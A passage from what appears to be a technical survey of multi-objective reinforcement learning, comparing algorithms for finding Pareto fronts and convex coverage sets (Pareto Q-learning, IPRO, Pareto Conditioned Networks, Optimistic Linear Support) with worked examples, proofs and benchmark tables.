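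The standard remedy is to accept a small error. Röpke and colleagues define an approximate Pareto front with tolerance $\varepsilon$ as a set that contains, for every vector on the true front, one that differs from it by at most $\varepsilon$ on each objective. A simple way to build one is to lay a grid over the possible values and keep one vector per cell. If the grid has $N_i$ intervals on objective $i$, the number of cells that can hold non-dominated vectors is at most

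$$\prod_i N_i - \prod_i (N_i - 1)$$

because a cell that is higher on every objective rules out the cells below it. In the three-action example, the scaled values run from 0 to 3. With cells 0.01 wide, the algorithm never has to store more than 599 vectors, instead of a million.

The errors add up over repeated backups. If each backup loses at most $\varepsilon$, the final loss can reach $\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \cdots = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $10\varepsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.9$. The grid also becomes much larger with more objectives, and with three, the same cell width allows up to 269,101 vectors.

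An approximate front can still contain unsupported policies. It may drop one that is close to another policy, but a user whose utility changes gradually with the value vector loses little. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* cites a bound of $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}\,L$ on this loss, where $n$ is the number of objectives and $L$ bounds how fast the utility can change.

### Pareto Q-learning

White's algorithm requires the transition probabilities, but Q-learning, a standard algorithm for a single objective, does not. Q-learning keeps a table with one value estimate for each state-action pair. After each step, it moves the estimate for the pair just visited towards the observed reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

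This update is hard to extend to sets. If a state-action pair has three stored vectors and the next state has five, it is unclear which of the three should move towards which of the five. One could label matching vectors, but the sets change during learning. New vectors appear when the agent tries new actions, and old ones drop out when better estimates dominate them.

Van Moffaert and Nowé's solution, Pareto Q-learning, is to store the immediate reward and the future separately. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the table holds the average immediate reward $\bar{\mathbf{r}}(s,a)$ and a set $ND(s,a)$ of non-dominated vectors available from the next state. Each learning step goes as follows:

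1. The agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and observes the reward vector and the next state $s'$.
2. It replaces $ND(s,a)$ with the vectors that are currently non-dominated among all actions in $s'$.
3. It updates the average $\bar{\mathbf{r}}(s,a)$ with the new reward.

Whenever the algorithm needs the full set for an action, it multiplies each vector in $ND(s,a)$ by $\gamma$ and adds $\bar{\mathbf{r}}(s,a)$, without having to match vectors with one another.

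The agent also has to decide which actions to try. It usually takes the most promising action and sometimes a random one, so it needs a rule for which action is most promising when each has a set of vectors. Van Moffaert and Nowé tested three rules. The first picks the action whose set has the largest hypervolume, which is the size of the region between the set and a fixed reference point that the set dominates. The second picks the action that contributes the most vectors to the state's non-dominated set. The third and simplest picks at random among all actions that contribute at least one. On a grid with random slips, the agent learned the front best with the third rule, because with the other two it kept favouring certain regions and stopped updating the rest.

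After learning, the user picks a vector from the starting state's set and the agent has to achieve it. The agent tracks this vector as it acts, because choosing any non-dominated action in each state can add up to a dominated policy. In Van Moffaert and Nowé's example, with $\gamma = 1$, the first action yields (0.2, 0) and leads to a state with three actions, worth (0.9, 0.5), (2.0, 0.4) and (0, 0.6). The starting state's set is therefore (1.1, 0.5), (2.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6). If the user picks (1.1, 0.5), the agent takes the first action, subtracts (0.2, 0), and looks for an action worth (0.9, 0.5). The vector (1.1, 0.5) is unsupported because it lies below the line between the other two, which passes through (1.1, 0.51), so Pareto Q-learning can find and carry out unsupported policies.

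### Tracking under uncertainty

When transitions are random, the algorithm stores a separate reward and set for each possible next state, counts how often each state occurs, and combines the sets using these frequencies as weights. It therefore has to learn a small model of the environment and process the $n^k$ combinations described above.

Tracking also becomes unreliable. Van Moffaert and Nowé replace the exact match with the nearest one, measured by the sum of the absolute differences on each objective. In the example with states $x$ and $y$, suppose the user picks (2.5,1). The agent takes action $a$, subtracts (1,0), divides by 0.5, and gets the target (3,2). This target is an average over $x$ and $y$, and neither state has a vector equal to it. The nearest vector is (4,0) in $x$ and (2,2) in $y$, but the policy worth (2.5,1) requires (0,4) in $x$ and (6,0) in $y$. By following the nearest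 matches, the agent gets (2.5,0.5) on average, the combination that the backup had pruned. An implementation could prevent this by recording which vectors went into each combination, but this would use more memory.

In Van Moffaert and Nowé's stochastic test of Pareto Q-learning, the average return of a tracked policy approached its target, but only 5% of moves were random. They do not formally prove that the algorithm converges, but they argue that it should because White's repeated pruning and the average rewards both converge. The algorithm also applies only to episodic tasks, and its tables limit it to small problems.

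### Learning with the Tchebycheff function

A less computationally demanding approach, used by Van Moffaert and colleagues in 2013, keeps one vector per state and action and compares actions with the Tchebycheff function, which can favour unsupported policies. Their version uses only the largest weighted shortfall from a reference point. This point is the best value seen so far on each objective plus a constant, so it moves during learning. Running the learner with many weightings yields a set of policies.

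Tchebycheff scores violate the Bellman equation's requirement that scores add up over time. Suppose the agent has collected (3,0) and can now choose between (1,1) and (0,3). With equal weights and a reference point of (5,5), the score is the larger of the two shortfalls from 5. Over the whole run, the first choice gives (4,1), with a shortfall of 4, and the second gives (3,3), with a shortfall of 2. But the learner compares only future rewards. Since (1,1) falls short by 4 and (0,3) by 5, it takes (1,1) and ends up with the worse total.

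The method can therefore reach unsupported policies, but it is not guaranteed to do so, or even to converge to a Pareto-optimal policy. In tests by Van Moffaert and colleagues, it found eight of the ten treasures in Deep Sea Treasure. They also tested it on a three-objective problem in which a car must escape a valley. With 64 weightings, it found 38 non-dominated policies and weighted sums found 25, while the known Pareto set has 470.

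### The November 2025 comparison

Shah and Jeewa compared weighted sums, the Tchebycheff function and Pareto Q-learning in November 2025. On the original, concave version of Deep Sea Treasure, they trained the weighted-sum and Tchebycheff learners with eleven weightings for 400,000 steps each, and averaged all results over ten random seeds.

| | Weighted sums | Tchebycheff | Pareto Q-learning | Reference front |
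| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policies found | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Hypervolume | 777.66 | 779.28 | 801.82 | 801.84 |

Pareto Q-learning settled after about 60,000 steps, while the other two learners took about 150,000. Shah and Jeewa report that Pareto Q-learning missed one solution, with a discounted treasure value of 6.78 and a time score of −7.46. That solution, which collects the treasure worth 24, is not Pareto-optimal at their discount factor of 0.9, so Pareto Q-learning found the complete front.

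The Tchebycheff learner found three policies here, compared with eight in the 2013 study, although both studies used the same discount factor and weight spacing. Differences in exploration may explain some of the gap, since the learner has no convergence guarantee and is likely to be sensitive to such details.

The other test was Four-Room, a grid where the agent collects three types of object and each type is an objective. It had too many states and actions for Pareto Q-learning to run. With 64 weightings, weighted sums reached a higher hypervolume than the Tchebycheff function (71.38 against 49) and found more solutions (12 against 9 in the results table, but 14 against 11 in the text). This shows that a function that can reach more of the front in theory may reach less of it in practice. Nobody knows the true front for this problem, so we can't tell how many unsupported policies either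 learner missed.

### What hypervolume hides

In the table above, weighted sums found only two policies, but these achieved 97% of the full hypervolume. Hypervolume is popular because adding a non-dominated vector always increases it, as long as the vector is better than the reference point on every objective. But the size of the increase depends heavily on the reference point. The next table compares the two extreme policies in Deep Sea Treasure with all ten, without discounting. The reference point has a treasure value of 0 and varies only in time.

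| Reference time | Two extreme policies | All ten policies | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 steps | 762 | 1,155 | 66% |
| 50 steps | 3,862 | 4,255 | 91% |
| 200 steps | 22,462 | 22,855 | 98% |

The eight missing policies always add 393 to the total area. Moving the reference point further away adds a large area that the extreme policies cover on their own, so the 393 becomes a smaller share of the total.

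In the experiments of *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, a baseline that found only the two extremes of the front had nearly the same hypervolume (22,437) as the method that found the whole front (22,845). *Pareto Conditioned Networks* therefore also reports the $\varepsilon$-indicator, the largest distance from any vector on the true front to the nearest one found. The baseline scored 0.667 and the better method 0.039 (lower is better). However, calculating the $\varepsilon$-indicator requires knowing the true front, and a single missing policy can make the score much worse.

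A high hypervolume is weak evidence that an algorithm finds unsupported policies. The number of policies found, or their distance from a known Pareto front, is better evidence.

### Requesting a return from a network

Pareto Conditioned Networks replace the tables with one neural network. The network takes the current state, a desired return for each objective, and a desired number of remaining steps, and outputs a score for each action. After every run, the algorithm computes the return obtained from each step onward. It then uses ordinary classification to train the network to pick the action the agent took at that step, given that return as the desired return.

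To improve, the algorithm picks a non-dominated return from its records, raises the target for one objective by a modest random amount, and runs the network with the new target. If the attempt succeeds, the better run becomes training data. The algorithm prunes its records to keep runs that are close to the current front and not too similar to one another.

The user gives the network a desired return instead of weights, so it can reach unsupported policies whatever the shape of the Pareto front. It also handles more objectives than most methods. On a grid problem with two to nine objectives, an evolutionary baseline matched or beat the network on the $\varepsilon$-indicator with up to four objectives, but did much worse with five or more.

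The main limitation of Pareto Conditioned Networks is that they learn from the returns of single runs. Repeating a run's actions is sure to reproduce its return only if the environment is deterministic. In a stochastic environment, a run may earn (10,10) by luck when the same actions earn (5,5) on average, and the network then learns to associate those actions with a return they rarely produce.

### Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation

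Röpke and colleagues developed Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO) for general MOMDPs, including stochastic ones. It starts by maximising and minimising each objective separately, which gives a box that must contain the whole Pareto front. Then it repeatedly chooses a point in the box, called a referent, and uses a procedure called a Pareto oracle to look for a policy that beats the referent on every objective.

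If the oracle finds a Pareto-optimal policy, IPRO can discard the part of the box that the policy dominates and the part that is better than the policy on all objectives, since no policy can exist there. If the oracle finds nothing, IPRO discards the part that is better than the referent on all objectives. The next referent is a corner of the region that remains.

The constant policies of the three-action example show how this works. Maximising each objective gives (3,0) and (0,3), so the box runs from (0,0) to (3,3). With (0,0) as the referent, the oracle must find a policy that scores above 0 on both objectives, and only $\pi_3$, worth (1,1), does. Any other Pareto-optimal policy must be better than $\pi_3$ on one objective and worse on the other, which leaves two rectangles to search, with lower corners (0,1) and (1,0). The oracle finds no policy above either corner, so the front is complete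 after three queries and includes the unsupported policy, $\pi_3$.

One way to build the oracle is to maximise the sum of the objectives, subject to the constraint that each objective exceeds the referent by some tolerance $\tau$. With the referent (0,0), the constraints exclude (3,0) and (0,3), which have higher sums than (1,1). The oracle can therefore find the unsupported policy with value (1,1), even though it maximises a plain sum.

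IPRO also bounds how far an undiscovered policy could be from the nearest known one on any objective. In the example, this bound is 3 before the first query and 1 after the query that finds $\pi_3$. Röpke and colleagues prove that the bound never increases, and that for any positive tolerance $\tau$ IPRO produces an approximate front in finitely many queries. The formula above for the number of grid cells, with intervals of width $\tau$, also gives the maximum number of queries. For values from 0 to 3 and a tolerance of 0.1, the maximum is 59 queries with two objectives, 2,611 with three and 102,719 with four.

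The guarantee's weak point is that it assumes a reliable oracle. Efficient exact methods exist for randomised policies in a known, finite problem, but the oracle's task is NP-hard for deterministic policies with memory, which are the policies that make the Pareto set worth computing. Röpke and colleagues therefore use deep reinforcement learning as an approximate oracle. They give the network the rewards collected so far as an extra input, which addresses the problem that makes the simple Tchebycheff learner fail. When a later result shows that an earlier failed search should have succeeded, IPRO corrects its record of the excluded regions.

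They tested IPRO with three learning algorithms (PPO, A2C and DQN) against Pareto Conditioned Networks and two methods built on weighted sums, GPI-LS and Envelope Q-learning. The table gives the largest distance from any policy on the front to the nearest policy found, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Deep Sea Treasure | Minecart | MO-Reacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
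| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| Pareto Conditioned Networks | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

On Deep Sea Treasure, the methods that can reach unsupported policies clearly perform best. On Minecart, a stochastic mining task designed to have a convex front, the methods built on weighted sums come closest to the front. MO-Reacher has four objectives and a mostly convex front, yet IPRO with A2C does best there, so the shape of the front doesn't fully explain the results. Röpke and colleagues estimated the true front by pooling the results of all the methods, so no method is penalized for missing a policy that all of them missed. IPRO tends to need more training data because it learns one policy at a time.

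### Newer methods that promise a Pareto front

C-MORL (Liu et al., 2025) first trains several policies on different weighted sums of the objectives. It then fills the gaps between them by maximising one objective while keeping the others above set thresholds. Like IPRO, it can find unsupported policies if policies must be deterministic. Allowing randomised policies makes the front convex, so no unsupported policies exist in that case.

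The same is true of the method that Kubo and colleagues published in May 2026. It uses a smooth version of the Tchebycheff function and searches among stationary randomised policies, whose attainable values form a convex set. Each round, it measures how much a small gain on each objective would raise the user's utility, uses the results as that round's weights, and improves the policy a little. Every round therefore has an ordinary additive reward, so the Bellman equation applies. Kubo and colleagues prove that the shortfall in utility after $k$ rounds is at most proportional to $1/k$.

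Where the front is a straight segment, a weighted sum is maximized either at one end or equally along the whole segment. The smooth Tchebycheff function instead has exactly one best value vector for each set of positive weights, and that vector moves gradually as the weights change. The method can therefore find intermediate compromises that a small convex coverage set leaves out, but all of them are supported.

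On eight benchmark tasks, its average rank among six methods was 1.75 for hypervolume, against 4.12 for C-MORL. For expected utility, the ranks were 3.12 and 3.62, with overlapping confidence intervals, so the advantage for users is less certain than the hypervolume ranks suggest. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that take the user's preferences as input, includes problems with non-convex fronts. On these problems, the smooth Tchebycheff function works better than weighted sums, but it still has trouble when the front is also in separate pieces.

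Other methods look for gaps in the front directly. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) identifies the larger missing regions and fine-tunes policies near them. Whether such a search can find unsupported policies depends on how it trains the new ones. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (Thakar, Dixit and Tumer, 2026) starts from a set of policies that each specialise in one objective. Its method, MAPEX, finds a gap between two existing policies and derives weights that point towards it. It then scores recorded actions by a weighted sum of their estimated advantages on each objective, and trains a new policy to imitate the best ones. By the paper's own figures, this takes 1,000 to 100,000 times less new training data. But MAPEX aims for the best policy under a weighted sum, so in effect it approximates a convex coverage set and could find an unsupported policy only by accident.

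*Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) also learns from recorded runs. It trains one large generative model on data from several simulated robots, then refines it on runs that are non-dominated, or nearly so, within the dataset. The model outperforms earlier methods on most tasks of D4MORL, a standard collection of such data. Selecting runs by Pareto dominance does not discard unsupported behaviour, but the model can learn such behaviour only if the dataset contains it. The user requests a trade-off by giving weights or a short description such as "run economically", rather than by naming a return as in Pareto Conditioned Networks, so they can obtain an unsupported policy in the data only if some weighting or description happens to lead to it.

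## The case for the convex coverage set

Finding a Pareto set takes a lot of computation, partly because the algorithm has to keep policies that no weighted sum of the objectives favours. Defenders of the convex coverage set argue that users can often do without these policies. A user with a linear utility never has a reason to choose one. A user with a non-linear utility may have a reason to, but if they are willing to randomise, some mixture of policies from the convex coverage set does at least as well on every objective.

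### When utility is linear

Hayes and colleagues note that utility is typically linear when every objective counts units of a good that the user buys or sells on an open market. For example, the revenue of the mining company described earlier is a weighted sum of the quantities it sells, even if prices change daily.

For any fixed weights $\mathbf{w}$, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP, which has a deterministic stationary optimal policy. Policies that randomise or depend on the history therefore can't achieve a higher weighted sum than the best deterministic stationary policy. Roijers and colleagues conclude that a convex coverage set of the deterministic stationary policies is also a convex coverage set of all policies. This set is finite, because $|A|$ actions in each of $|S|$ states allow only $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic stationary policies.

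Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use an example with two states and two actions. Whatever the action, the next state is equally likely to be either of the two. The available rewards are (1,5) and (5,1) in the first state, and (10,1) and (5,2) in the second. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and a start in the first state, the expected discounted number of visits is 1.5 to the first state and 0.5 to the second. This gives the following values, where $w$ is the weight on the first objective:

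| Reward chosen in first state | Reward chosen in second state | Value vector | Best when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1,5) | (5,2) | (4, 8.5) | $w \le 1/6$ |
| (1,5) | (10,1) | (6.5, 8) | $1/6 \le w \le 1/2$ |
| (5,1) | (10,1) | (12.5, 2) | $w \ge 1/2$ |
| (5,1) | (5,2) | (10, 2.5) | never |

All four policies are Pareto-optimal among deterministic stationary policies, but the first three form a convex coverage set. The algorithm can discard the fourth without lowering the maximum utility available to any user with a linear utility function.

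Linear utility also removes the need to search through non-stationary policies. In the three-action example, a policy that alternates between $a_1$ and $a_2$ can dominate $\pi_3$. But its weighted sum is always an average of $3w$ and $3(1-w)$, the scores of $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, so it never exceeds the higher of the two.

This argument is strongest when a market sets the weights and weaker when an engineer adopts a weighted sum for convenience. Hayes and colleagues report that wind farm controllers often maximise a weighted sum of power output and wear on the turbines, although they expect the operators' real preferences to be non-linear. Even a mining company has a non-linear utility if it sells enough of a mineral to drive down the price.

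### Mixing members of the set

The other argument doesn't require a linear utility. Suppose a mixture policy picks policy $\pi_i$ with probability $p_i$ at the start of a run. Its value vector is the corresponding average:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\text{mix}} = \sum_i p_i \mathbf{V}^{\pi_i}$$

In the three-action example, an even mixture of $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ has the scaled value (1.5,1.5), which dominates the (1,1) of $\pi_3$. So does any mixture that picks $\pi_1$ with a probability from 1/3 to 2/3. The user with the Tchebycheff utility described earlier preferred $\pi_3$ to $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, but prefers the even mixture to all three, because its utility is −1.275, compared with −1.53 for $\pi_3$.

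For every policy, some mixture of policies from a finite convex coverage set is at least as good on every objective. Roijers and colleagues credit this general theorem to 2009 work by Vamplew and others.

To prove it, let $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N$ be the members of the set, and let $\pi$ be any policy, possibly one that randomises or has memory. Let $K$ be the set of vectors that some mixture of the members matches or exceeds on all objectives. We want to show that $\mathbf{V}^{\pi}$ is in $K$.

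Suppose it is not. Since $K$ is closed and convex, the separating hyperplane theorem gives a non-zero vector of weights $\mathbf{w}$ such that

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi} > \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{x} \in K$$

None of these weights can be negative, because $K$ contains vectors with arbitrarily low values on each objective, and a negative weight would give those vectors arbitrarily high scores. We can therefore rescale the weights to sum to one. Each $\mathbf{V}^{\pi_i}$ is in $K$, so $\pi$ scores higher than every member of the set under this weighting. This contradicts the definition of a convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every weighting.

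The theorem covers every increasing utility function of expected returns. If a mixture is at least as good as $\pi$ on every objective, its utility is at least as high. A finite list of deterministic stationary policies is therefore enough for all users with such a utility function. In the three-action example, a user who can randomise needs only $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, however many vectors a set-valued backup would store.

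Deep Sea Treasure shows how large the improvement can be. Tossing a coin between the nearest and furthest treasures gives an average treasure of 62.5 in an average of 10 steps. This dominates the direct routes to the treasures worth 24 and 50, which take 13 and 14 steps. But half of the runs end with a treasure worth only 1, which is why some users object to lotteries.

### Which policies to mix

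Roijers and colleagues point out that a mixture of supported policies is Pareto-optimal only if the policies are adjacent, meaning that the line between their value vectors lies on the outer surface. In the two-state example, an even mixture of the policies worth (4, 8.5) and (12.5, 2) is worth (8.25, 5.25). Choosing the policy worth (6.5, 8) with probability 0.7 and the one worth (12.5, 2) with probability 0.3 gives (8.3, 6.2), which is better on both objectives.

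With two objectives, joining each value vector to its neighbours gives the whole front, but Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) show in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that joining neighbours in pairs isn't enough with three or more. The front can contain flat faces with several corners, and it can contain an edge without containing any of the faces that meet there. Drawing the full front therefore takes more work after finding its corners. A user who knows their utility function doesn't need to draw the front, because they can search directly for the mixing probabilities with the highest utility. With $d$ objectives, they never need to mix more than $d$ policies.

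### Occupancy measures

An agent following a mixture policy has to remember which policy it picked at the start. A stationary randomised policy can achieve the same value vector without memory. In *A note on the structure of value spaces*, Wakuta (1999) proved that if the values of some deterministic stationary policies span a face of the attainable values, randomising among these policies can produce any point on that face. Roijers and colleagues cite Wakuta for an alternative proof that a convex coverage set suffices, with stationary randomised policies in place of mixtures.

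The reason is easiest to see with occupancy measures. The discounted occupancy measure of a policy gives the share of time that it spends on each pair of state and action, with later steps counting for less:

$$x^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\big[\,p_0(s,a) + \gamma\,p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2\,p_2(s,a) + \cdots\,\big]$$

Here $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that, at step $t$, the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. If $\mathbf{r}(s,a)$ is the average reward vector for taking action $a$ in state $s$, then

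$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \sum_{s,a} x^{\pi}(s,a)\,\mathbf{r}(s,a)$$

The value vector is therefore linear in the occupancy measure, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same value on every objective.

The shares must be non-negative. They must also satisfy one linear equation for each state $s'$, where $\mu(s')$ is the probability of starting there:

$$\sum_a x(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a} T(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a)$$

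The left-hand side is the total share of time spent in $s'$. On the right, the first term comes from runs that start in $s'$ and the second from runs that arrive there from some state, possibly $s'$ itself. These equations hold for every policy, including those with memory.

Conversely, any non-negative $x$ that satisfies the equations is the occupancy measure of a stationary policy. To find this policy, choose each action in proportion to its share:

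$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_b x(s,b)}$$

If a state's total share is zero, $\pi$ can take any action there. Once these probabilities are fixed, the equations have exactly one solution for the share of time in each state, because $\gamma < 1$. Both $x$ and the occupancy measure of $\pi$ solve the equations, so they are equal.

Every policy, however complicated, therefore has the same value vector as some stationary randomised policy. In the three-action example at $\gamma = 0.9$, alternating between $a_1$ and $a_2$ gives $a_1$ a discounted share of $1/1.9$, or about 53%. A stationary policy that picks $a_1$ with this probability at every step, and $a_2$ otherwise, has the same value vector, (1.58, 1.42).

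The probabilities at each step can differ from the mixing probabilities. Suppose a robot starts in one room, where each step of work earns (1,0), and can move permanently to a second room, where each step earns (0,1). Moving takes one step and earns nothing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always staying has the scaled value (1,0), and moving at once has the value (0,0.9), so an even mixture is worth (0.5,0.45). In this mixture, staying takes up 0.5 of the discounted time and moving takes up 0.05, so the equivalent stationary policy moves with probability $0.05/0.55$, or about 9%, at each step in the first room. Moving with probability 50% at each step would give about (0.09,0.82), since the robot would soon leave the first room.

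In *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum study the opposite conversion, which they call splitting. Splitting expresses the occupancy measure of a randomised stationary policy as a weighted average of those of simpler policies, such as deterministic ones. In the robot example, the policy of moving with probability 50% at each step splits into always staying with probability 1/11 and moving at once with probability 10/11.

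### The shape of the attainable values

In a finite problem, the occupancy measures are the solutions to a finite set of linear equations and inequalities. They form a convex polytope, a bounded shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. The value vector is linear in the occupancy measure, so the attainable values also form a convex polytope.

Each corner of the set of attainable values is the value of a deterministic stationary policy. For any corner, there are weights, some possibly negative, that give it a higher score than every other attainable point. The ordinary MDP with these weights has a deterministic stationary optimal policy, whose value must be that corner. Li and colleagues prove the same result.

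Problems with a fixed number of steps have a similar connection with linear programming, the optimization of linear functions under linear constraints. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (Mifrani and Noll, 2025) shows that Pareto-optimal policies correspond to the efficient solutions of a linear program with several objectives, and uses this to list all the Pareto-optimal deterministic policies.

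### A belief in the reinforcement learning literature

Lu and colleagues prove that the attainable values of stationary policies form a convex set, so every policy that is Pareto-optimal among stationary randomised policies is best under some non-negative weighting. They say researchers had believed for more than a decade that the set had an irregular shape, and argue that this belief was the main reason people thought weighted sums couldn't find all Pareto-optimal policies.

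Their main proof shows, without using occupancy measures, that if a policy isn't optimal under any weighting of the objectives, even one with negative weights, then small changes to its action probabilities can move its value vector in any direction. Every point on the line segment between two attainable value vectors is therefore attainable too.

Lu and colleagues give a second proof based on occupancy measures, and acknowledge that the result follows from the theory of constrained MDPs. A constrained MDP maximises one reward while keeping others within set limits, so solving one also requires knowing which combinations of values are attainable. They credit Kallenberg with proving in 1983 that the set of occupancy measures is convex. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* extends the approach to countably many states and actions, proves that stationary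 policies are optimal for the constrained problem, and derives a linear program to compute them.

Weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal policies when policies must be deterministic. The mistake was to extend this limitation to all stationary policies. Roijers and colleagues had already written in 2013 that a convex coverage set suffices when policies may randomise. In the two-state example, the deterministic policy worth (10, 2.5) is unsupported. But a stochastic policy that always takes the action worth (10, 1) in the second state, and picks (5, 1) with probability 0.6 in the first, gets (10.1, 4.4), which is better on both objectives.

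An algorithm that maximises the weighted sum may also miss a policy that is optimal under some weighting. The policy with value (10.1, 4.4) is optimal only at $w = 0.5$, where it ties with two deterministic policies, and algorithms have trouble finding such policies in practice.

### The six cases

Roijers and colleagues combine these results in a table. The solution depends on whether the user needs one policy or several, whether the utility is linear, and whether policies may randomise.

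| Utility function | Policies allowed | One policy needed (known weights) | Several policies needed (unknown weights or decision support) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Deterministic or randomised | One deterministic stationary policy | Convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies |
| Increasing, possibly non-linear | Deterministic only | One deterministic non-stationary policy | Pareto coverage set of deterministic non-stationary policies |
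| Increasing, possibly non-linear | Randomised too | One mixture of two or more deterministic stationary policies | Convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies |

Only one of the six cases requires a Pareto coverage set. In that case, the user needs several policies, the utility may be non-linear, and policies must be deterministic. Roijers and colleagues call this surprising, since Pareto optimality is the most common solution concept for multi-objective problems.

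Hayes and colleagues turn the utility-based approach behind this table into a procedure. The designer first collects whatever is known about the user's utility and decides which kinds of policy are acceptable. This information determines which set to compute, and the designer then chooses an algorithm. Finally, the designer needs a way for the user to pick a policy from the set. If the set is small, the user can look at all the value vectors. If it is large, the system may have to ask the user to compare some of the policies and estimate their utility function from the answers.

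### Assumptions

For non-linear utilities, the result depends most on the freedom to randomise. If a hospital or regulator forbids randomisation, an unsupported policy may have no replacement.

It also depends on applying the utility function to expected returns (SER) rather than to each run (ESR). Recall the user who scores totals by the smaller of the two, and a state that offers a choice between (4,4) and (0,5). Suppose half of the runs reach this state with (3,3) and the other half with (5,0). A policy with memory can take (4,4) after (3,3) and (0,5) after (5,0), so its total averages (6,6). A policy without memory that tosses a coin between the two actions has the same average, so both policies have a utility of 6 under SER. Under ESR, the policy with memory still scores 6, but the coin toss scores 4.75. The theorem guarantees equal averages, but a user who cares about individual runs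 may have good reason to prefer one policy to another with the same average.

The theorem also assumes a fixed starting distribution. Lu and colleagues consider a stricter comparison, in which one policy dominates another only if it is at least as good on every objective from every starting state. In their two-state example, one policy picks each action with probability 0.5. Another policy can beat it on both objectives from the first state, but no stationary policy can do so from both states at once. The random policy is therefore Pareto-optimal under this comparison, even though no weighting of the two objectives makes it best from the first state. If the states are all reachable from one another, the difference between the two comparisons disappears as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

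The assumption of finitely many states and actions matters more for the size of the set than for mixing. In *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025) study problems with general state spaces in which every run eventually stops earning rewards, and long runs become rare at a rate that holds for all policies. They prove that, with $d$ objectives, a mixture of $d+1$ deterministic stationary policies can match the value vector of any policy. In a related result, Piunovskiy and Zhang's *Extreme Occupation Measures in Markov Decision Processes with an Absorbing State* proves that every finite occupancy measure that is not an average of others comes from a deterministic stationary policy.

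But a convex coverage set may need to be infinite in such problems. Suppose there is one state, and the agent can choose any reward on the quarter-circle from (1,0) to (0,1). Each weighting has a different best action, so no finite set covers every weighting.

Some continuous problems don't require randomised policies. If no single state ever has a positive probability, deterministic policies can reach every attainable value vector. They can choose actions based on fine details of the state, which vary from run to run much like the outcome of a coin toss.

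## Algorithms that compute the convex coverage set

Every finite problem has a finite convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies, but finding it by checking all such policies quickly becomes impractical, since ten states with four actions each already allow more than a million. Most algorithms instead use how the best attainable score changes with the weights.

### The best score as a function of the weights

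Let $V^*(\mathbf{w})$ be the highest score that any policy attains under the weights $\mathbf{w}$:

$$V^*(\mathbf{w}) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi}$$

Each policy's score is linear in the weights. With two objectives and weight $w$ on the first, a policy worth (6.5, 8) scores $6.5w + 8(1-w) = 8 - 1.5w$, which is a straight line when plotted against $w$. The function $V^*$ is the height of the highest line at each $w$, so it is made of straight pieces, and it is convex because a maximum of linear functions is convex. The policies whose lines form this upper edge are a convex coverage set.

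The four policies in the earlier two-state example have the lines $8.5 - 4.5w$ for (4, 8.5), $8 - 1.5w$ for (6.5, 8), $2 + 10.5w$ for (12.5, 2) and $2.5 + 7.5w$ for (10, 2.5). The upper edge changes slope at $w = 1/6$ and $w = 1/2$. The fourth line lies below the upper edge everywhere because its policy is unsupported.

### Optimistic Linear Support

Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek (2015), in *Computing Convex Coverage Sets for Faster Multi-objective Coordination*, describe an algorithm that finds this upper edge by solving a series of ordinary single-objective problems. Optimistic Linear Support (OLS) goes as follows:

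1. Solve the problem with all the weight on one objective, for each objective in turn, and store the value vectors.
2. Find the corner weights, where the upper edge of the stored lines changes slope.
3. For each corner weight, compute an upper bound on how much a new policy could improve the score there.
4. Solve the problem at the corner weight with the largest bound. If the solution is new, store it and update the corners.
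5. Stop when no corner weight has any possible improvement left.

The bound in step 3 comes from earlier solves, each of which gives the maximum score any policy can reach at its weight. In the two-state example, solving at $w = 0$ gives (4, 8.5) and solving at $w = 1$ gives (12.5, 2). Their lines cross at $w = 13/30$, or about 0.43, where both score 6.55. No policy can exceed 12.5 on the first objective or 8.5 on the second, so no policy can score more than 10.23 at this corner, an improvement of at most 3.68.

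| Solve | Weight $w$ | Possible improvement | Vector returned | Actual improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | – | (4, 8.5) | – |
| 2 | 1 | – | (12.5, 2) | – |
| 3 | 0.43 | 3.68 | (6.5, 8) | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 | (6.5, 8) or (12.5, 2) | 0 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.31 | (4, 8.5) or (6.5, 8) | 0 |

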